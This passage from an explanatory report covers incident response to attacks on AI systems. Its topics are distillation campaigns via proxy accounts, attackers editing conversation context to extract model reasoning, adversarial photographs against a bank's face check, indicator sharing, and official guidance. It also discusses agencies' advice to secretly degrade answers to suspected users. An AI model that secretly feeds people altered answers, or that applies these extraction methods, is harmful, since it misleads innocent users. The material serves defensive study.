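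But keeping everything indefinitely would create a privacy risk. The forty photographs show real faces, and some may belong to victims of identity theft. Language model logs can be just as sensitive. According to Anthropic, when Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude, the requests contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. The bank could keep basic logs for a year, delete most images much sooner, and keep images from suspicious cases under tighter access controls.

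### Indicators made for AI systems

Saved records are more useful if the bank can compare them with earlier attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues propose extending indicators of compromise to cover suspicious model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), unusual patterns in datasets, and modified training scripts. They list existing examples, including the hashes of malicious model files that the security company ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face.

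An ordinary hash can identify only exact copies, so Krawczyk and colleagues also review ways to measure similarity. In deep hashing, a neural network converts features of a model or dataset into a short string of ones and zeros, so similar items get similar strings. The distance between two items is the number of positions at which their strings differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ at one of eight positions, which suggests a close relationship, while 10110010 and 01001101 differ at all eight.

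Other methods come from malware analysis. Fuzzy hashing detects partial matches between files, and algorithms such as TLSH and LZJD produce short summaries that a computer can compare quickly. In a review mainly about model files and datasets, Krawczyk and colleagues suggest combining several methods with exact searches and filters for behaviour and timing. They did not test how well these methods would recognise attacks on a deployed model.

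Adapting them to the bank's case would take some care. A fingerprint of a whole photograph would mostly describe the face, so two attacks by the same person on different faces might look unrelated. The bank would do better to fingerprint an estimate of the perturbation. Even then, a match might only mean that two attackers used the same popular program.

False matches also build up quickly. Suppose the bank compares 10,000 uploads a day with 1,000 stored indicators, and an unrelated pair matches once in a million comparisons. The bank would make ten million comparisons and get about ten false matches every day. It could treat a match as a reason to look at an account, but not to close it.

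Records of prompts are also uneven. Krawczyk and colleagues summarise a review in which the security company HiddenLayer recommended only four of 11 prompt-injection datasets. HiddenLayer rejected one dataset that had 602,000 samples but no labels to separate attacks from harmless text, and recommended another that had only 5,000 labelled samples.

### Blocking at once or watching

If the bank freezes the forty accounts today, the attacker will learn which accounts the bank has found, whereas waiting may let the bank find others. Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, which shows why waiting can be worthwhile. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, some Chinese companies have automated this switch, so a ban may interrupt them only briefly.

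Anthropic says it tries to attribute the activity of proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one. While it works on attribution, it still blocks requests that it is confident belong to a distillation campaign and bans the associated accounts. Watching a campaign can also reveal what the attacker wants. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow the work from data collection to launch.

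An invented example shows when waiting is worth the harm it allows. Suppose that watching the forty accounts for three days would cost the bank 6 units of harm in extra fraud. If the attacker is organised, the bank would find the rest of the network and save 20 units by closing it all at once. If not, there would be nothing more to find. With a probability p that the attacker is organised, the expected gain from watching is

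20p − 6

which is positive only if p is above 30%. The earlier estimates for a bespoke attack fall on both sides of this line, if we treat a well-resourced attacker as an organised one:

| Assumption about bespoke attacks | Chance that the attacker is organised | Expected gain from watching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare among ordinary attackers | 51% | +4.2 | Watch |
| Rare, but the analyst sometimes mistakes a public tool for a bespoke one | 25% | −1.0 | Block |
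| Common among ordinary attackers | 9.5% | −4.1 | Block |

The photographs are the same in all three rows, and only the bank's assumptions about other attackers and its own analyst differ.

The threshold is the cost of watching divided by the expected saving. If the bank had only a 60% chance of finding the rest of an organised attacker's network, the expected saving would fall from 20 units to 12 and the threshold would rise to 50%. The cost may also grow each day. If the harm to the bank was 2 units on the first day and doubled on each of the next two, watching for all three days would cost 14 units. With the original saving of 20 units, the threshold would then be 70%.

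As a middle option, the bank could leave the accounts open but hold their outgoing payments, showing the message customers normally see during a routine check. If this cut the cost of watching to 1 unit, the threshold would fall to 5%, and watching would be worthwhile even at 9.5%. But the attacker might notice the delay and abandon the other accounts. If that halved the saving to 10 units, the threshold would be 10%, so the bank should block the accounts.

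When the potential harm is severe, an organisation should block the attacker immediately, whoever they are. If three days of watching could cause 30 units of harm, the gain would be negative even if the bank was certain that the attacker was organised. This would apply if the attacker was emptying customers' savings or preparing to wipe the bank's systems. Likewise, an AI provider should not keep helping someone with a biological weapon in order to learn who else is involved.

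A bank that decides to watch should first agree on when to stop. It might block at once if money leaves an account or a new victim appears. Otherwise, it might block after three days, or sooner if a full day passes without a new link. One named person should have the authority to end the operation, because investigators who are learning a lot from an attacker have a reason to keep going.

### Giving suspected attackers worse answers

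An AI provider can also let a suspected distiller continue but give it less useful answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence" malicious requests, with no notice to the user.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know it. A customer whose account has been closed can at least complain, but one who receives a subtly wrong answer may put it in a medical summary or a piece of software.

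False positives are likely because distillers and ordinary developers make similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes five common methods of distillation and notes that each also has benign uses. For example, many developers use a strong model to grade the outputs of a weaker one. A distiller may do the same and ask the strong model to explain its grading in full, because the explanations are useful training data. A developer who wants to understand a bad grade would ask for the same explanation.

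The difference between "suspected" and "high-confidence" therefore matters. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are distillers, and it alters its answers to every customer its detector flags. The detector catches 90 of the distillers. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other customers, about 500 innocent people will get altered answers, and only 15% of those affected will be distillers. If it wrongly flags 0.01%, about ten innocent people will be affected, and 90% of those affected will be distillers. Whether ten is acceptable depends on how the altered answers could harm them.

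Organised attackers may also be the best protected against subtle changes to a model's answers. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. A distiller could send the same test questions through several accounts and discard any account whose answers differed. An ordinary customer with one account can't make that comparison, so subtle changes could do more harm to wrongly suspected customers than to the companies they were meant for.

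Relayed requests make the problem worse. If Anthropic had altered its answers to the questions that Moonshot passed on, it would have misled some Kimi users who did not know they were using Claude.

A fairer countermeasure removes something attackers need but ordinary customers don't. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before responding, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. Attackers commonly do this to get Claude to reveal the reasoning. Some honest developers may find these limits inconvenient, but none of them receive false information.

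Anthropic can also require the user of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. This gives a wrongly suspected customer a chance to clear their name. Verification won't stop a proxy network that can forge documents or recruit real people, but it makes each new account more expensive.

The bank could similarly hide the exact confidence score and return only "accepted" or "try again". Customers don't need the score, and without it an attacker who adjusts a photograph step by step would learn much less from each attempt. This would not stop an attacker who prepares the photographs on a surrogate model.

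Altered answers may still be useful as evidence. If a provider inserted a harmless but very unusual detail into some answers, and a rival's model later repeated it, this would suggest that the rival had trained on those answers, which logs alone can't show. But it would not prove that the rival ran the accounts, because the rival might have bought the answers from a reseller or collected them from a public web page.

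### Sharing intelligence

An attacker who spreads requests over several providers may look ordinary to each of them. Suppose a distiller sends 10,000 requests a day, divided equally among five companies that each investigate customers who send more than 5,000. Each company sees 2,000 requests and does nothing. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies deliberately divide their work this way, and they recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and access resellers compare what they see.

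The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is one place to do this. It announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Johnson reports that after the July campaign, OpenAI gave information about the incident to groups including the Forum and said that other companies' models had the same weakness. Other developers could check for the weakness whether or not OpenAI was right about Moonshot. For this reason, information about a method is often the most useful kind to share.

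Saha and colleagues found that much of the useful information sharing in network security happens in small private groups. One analyst runs a group of about 150 people who ask each other every day whether anyone has seen a particular piece of malware. The bank could ask a similar group of banks about its photographs. Members have to trust each other, because an attacker who learned what the group knew could change tactics.

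The analysts also described problems that will probably recur with AI:

- Reports can arrive too late. One analyst said that by the time a commercial supplier passes on a malicious address, the attack has often moved elsewhere.
- Different organisations use different names for the same attacker, as 13 of the 15 analysts complained.
- Automated systems can spread mistakes. A report might mention a malicious page on Google's website, for example, and a careless program could then mark the whole of Google as dangerous.
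- Governments rarely share attacks on their own systems with each other, because the details may be secret.

Sharing IP addresses with other organisations is especially risky when attackers use proxy networks. If one company lists the address of a home internet connection that a proxy service has rented, another might block the family that lives there. A shared indicator should therefore come with the date of the observation, the evidence behind it, the sender's confidence and an expiry date. Recipients should also record where they got it, so they do not mistake copies of one report for independent sightings.

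The Forum's members compete with each other and may be reluctant to reveal weaknesses or details about customers. The bank, the ministry and the telecoms operator aren't members, so they depend on what their suppliers pass on. They could, for example, ask for a contract term that requires the supplier to report attacks on other customers' copies of the same model within a set number of days.

### Official guidance

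Official advice, like the analysts', is to contain an attack without waiting to identify the attacker. The 2012 edition of NIST's guide to handling computer security incidents told responders to stay focused on containment and recovery, because tracing an attacking machine can be slow and futile. It also said that delaying containment is dangerous, and that an organisation that knowingly lets an intrusion continue may be liable if the intruder uses its systems to attack someone else. A bank that wants to delay containment to watch its attacker should therefore consult its lawyers first.

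NIST replaced that edition in April 2025 with Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, which treats incident response as part of managing risk across the organisation. It covers six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It recommends preserving the integrity of incident data and recording where the data came from, which the bank would need to do if it wanted to use the photographs in court. The guide applies to computer systems in general and contains little about models.

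The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, fills some of this gap with its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025). The framework adapts NIST's approach for attacks such as prompt injection and the poisoning of an AI agent's memory. It recommends that organisations record prompts, the model's activity, the tools an agent used and changes to its memory, most of which an ordinary server log would leave out.

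A company can use CISA's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) without having identified the attacker. The playbook is mainly about sharing information. It gives companies checklists for voluntarily reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains the legal protections for those who report. CISA developed it after two exercises in 2024 that simulated AI incidents.

None of these three guides tells an organisation how strong an attacker to prepare for. RAND, an American research institute, offers a way to decide in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report is about the theft of model weights and divides operations into five levels:

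| Level | Kind of operation | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
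| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

RAND classifies operations rather than attackers, so the same intelligence service could run a level 5 operation against one target and only a level 4 operation against another. An organisation can use the levels to choose its defences based on what its model is worth to an attacker, instead of trying to infer the attacker's strength from each incident.

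A high-threat deployer is safer if it prepares for a serious opponent before it tries to attribute an attack. A ministry that expects level 4 operations should not relax because it has found a downloaded tool in its logs. A bespoke attack could justify more investigation, but the ministry should already have the logs, access controls and backups it would need against a serious opponent.

The scales need regular revision. Jacob Klein of Anthropic estimated that GTG-1002's operation would have needed about ten people without its AI framework, the team size RAND gives for level 3. If a few people with AI agents can now do that work, an organisation that prepared only for level 2 may face level 3 attacks from opponents it had dismissed as too small.
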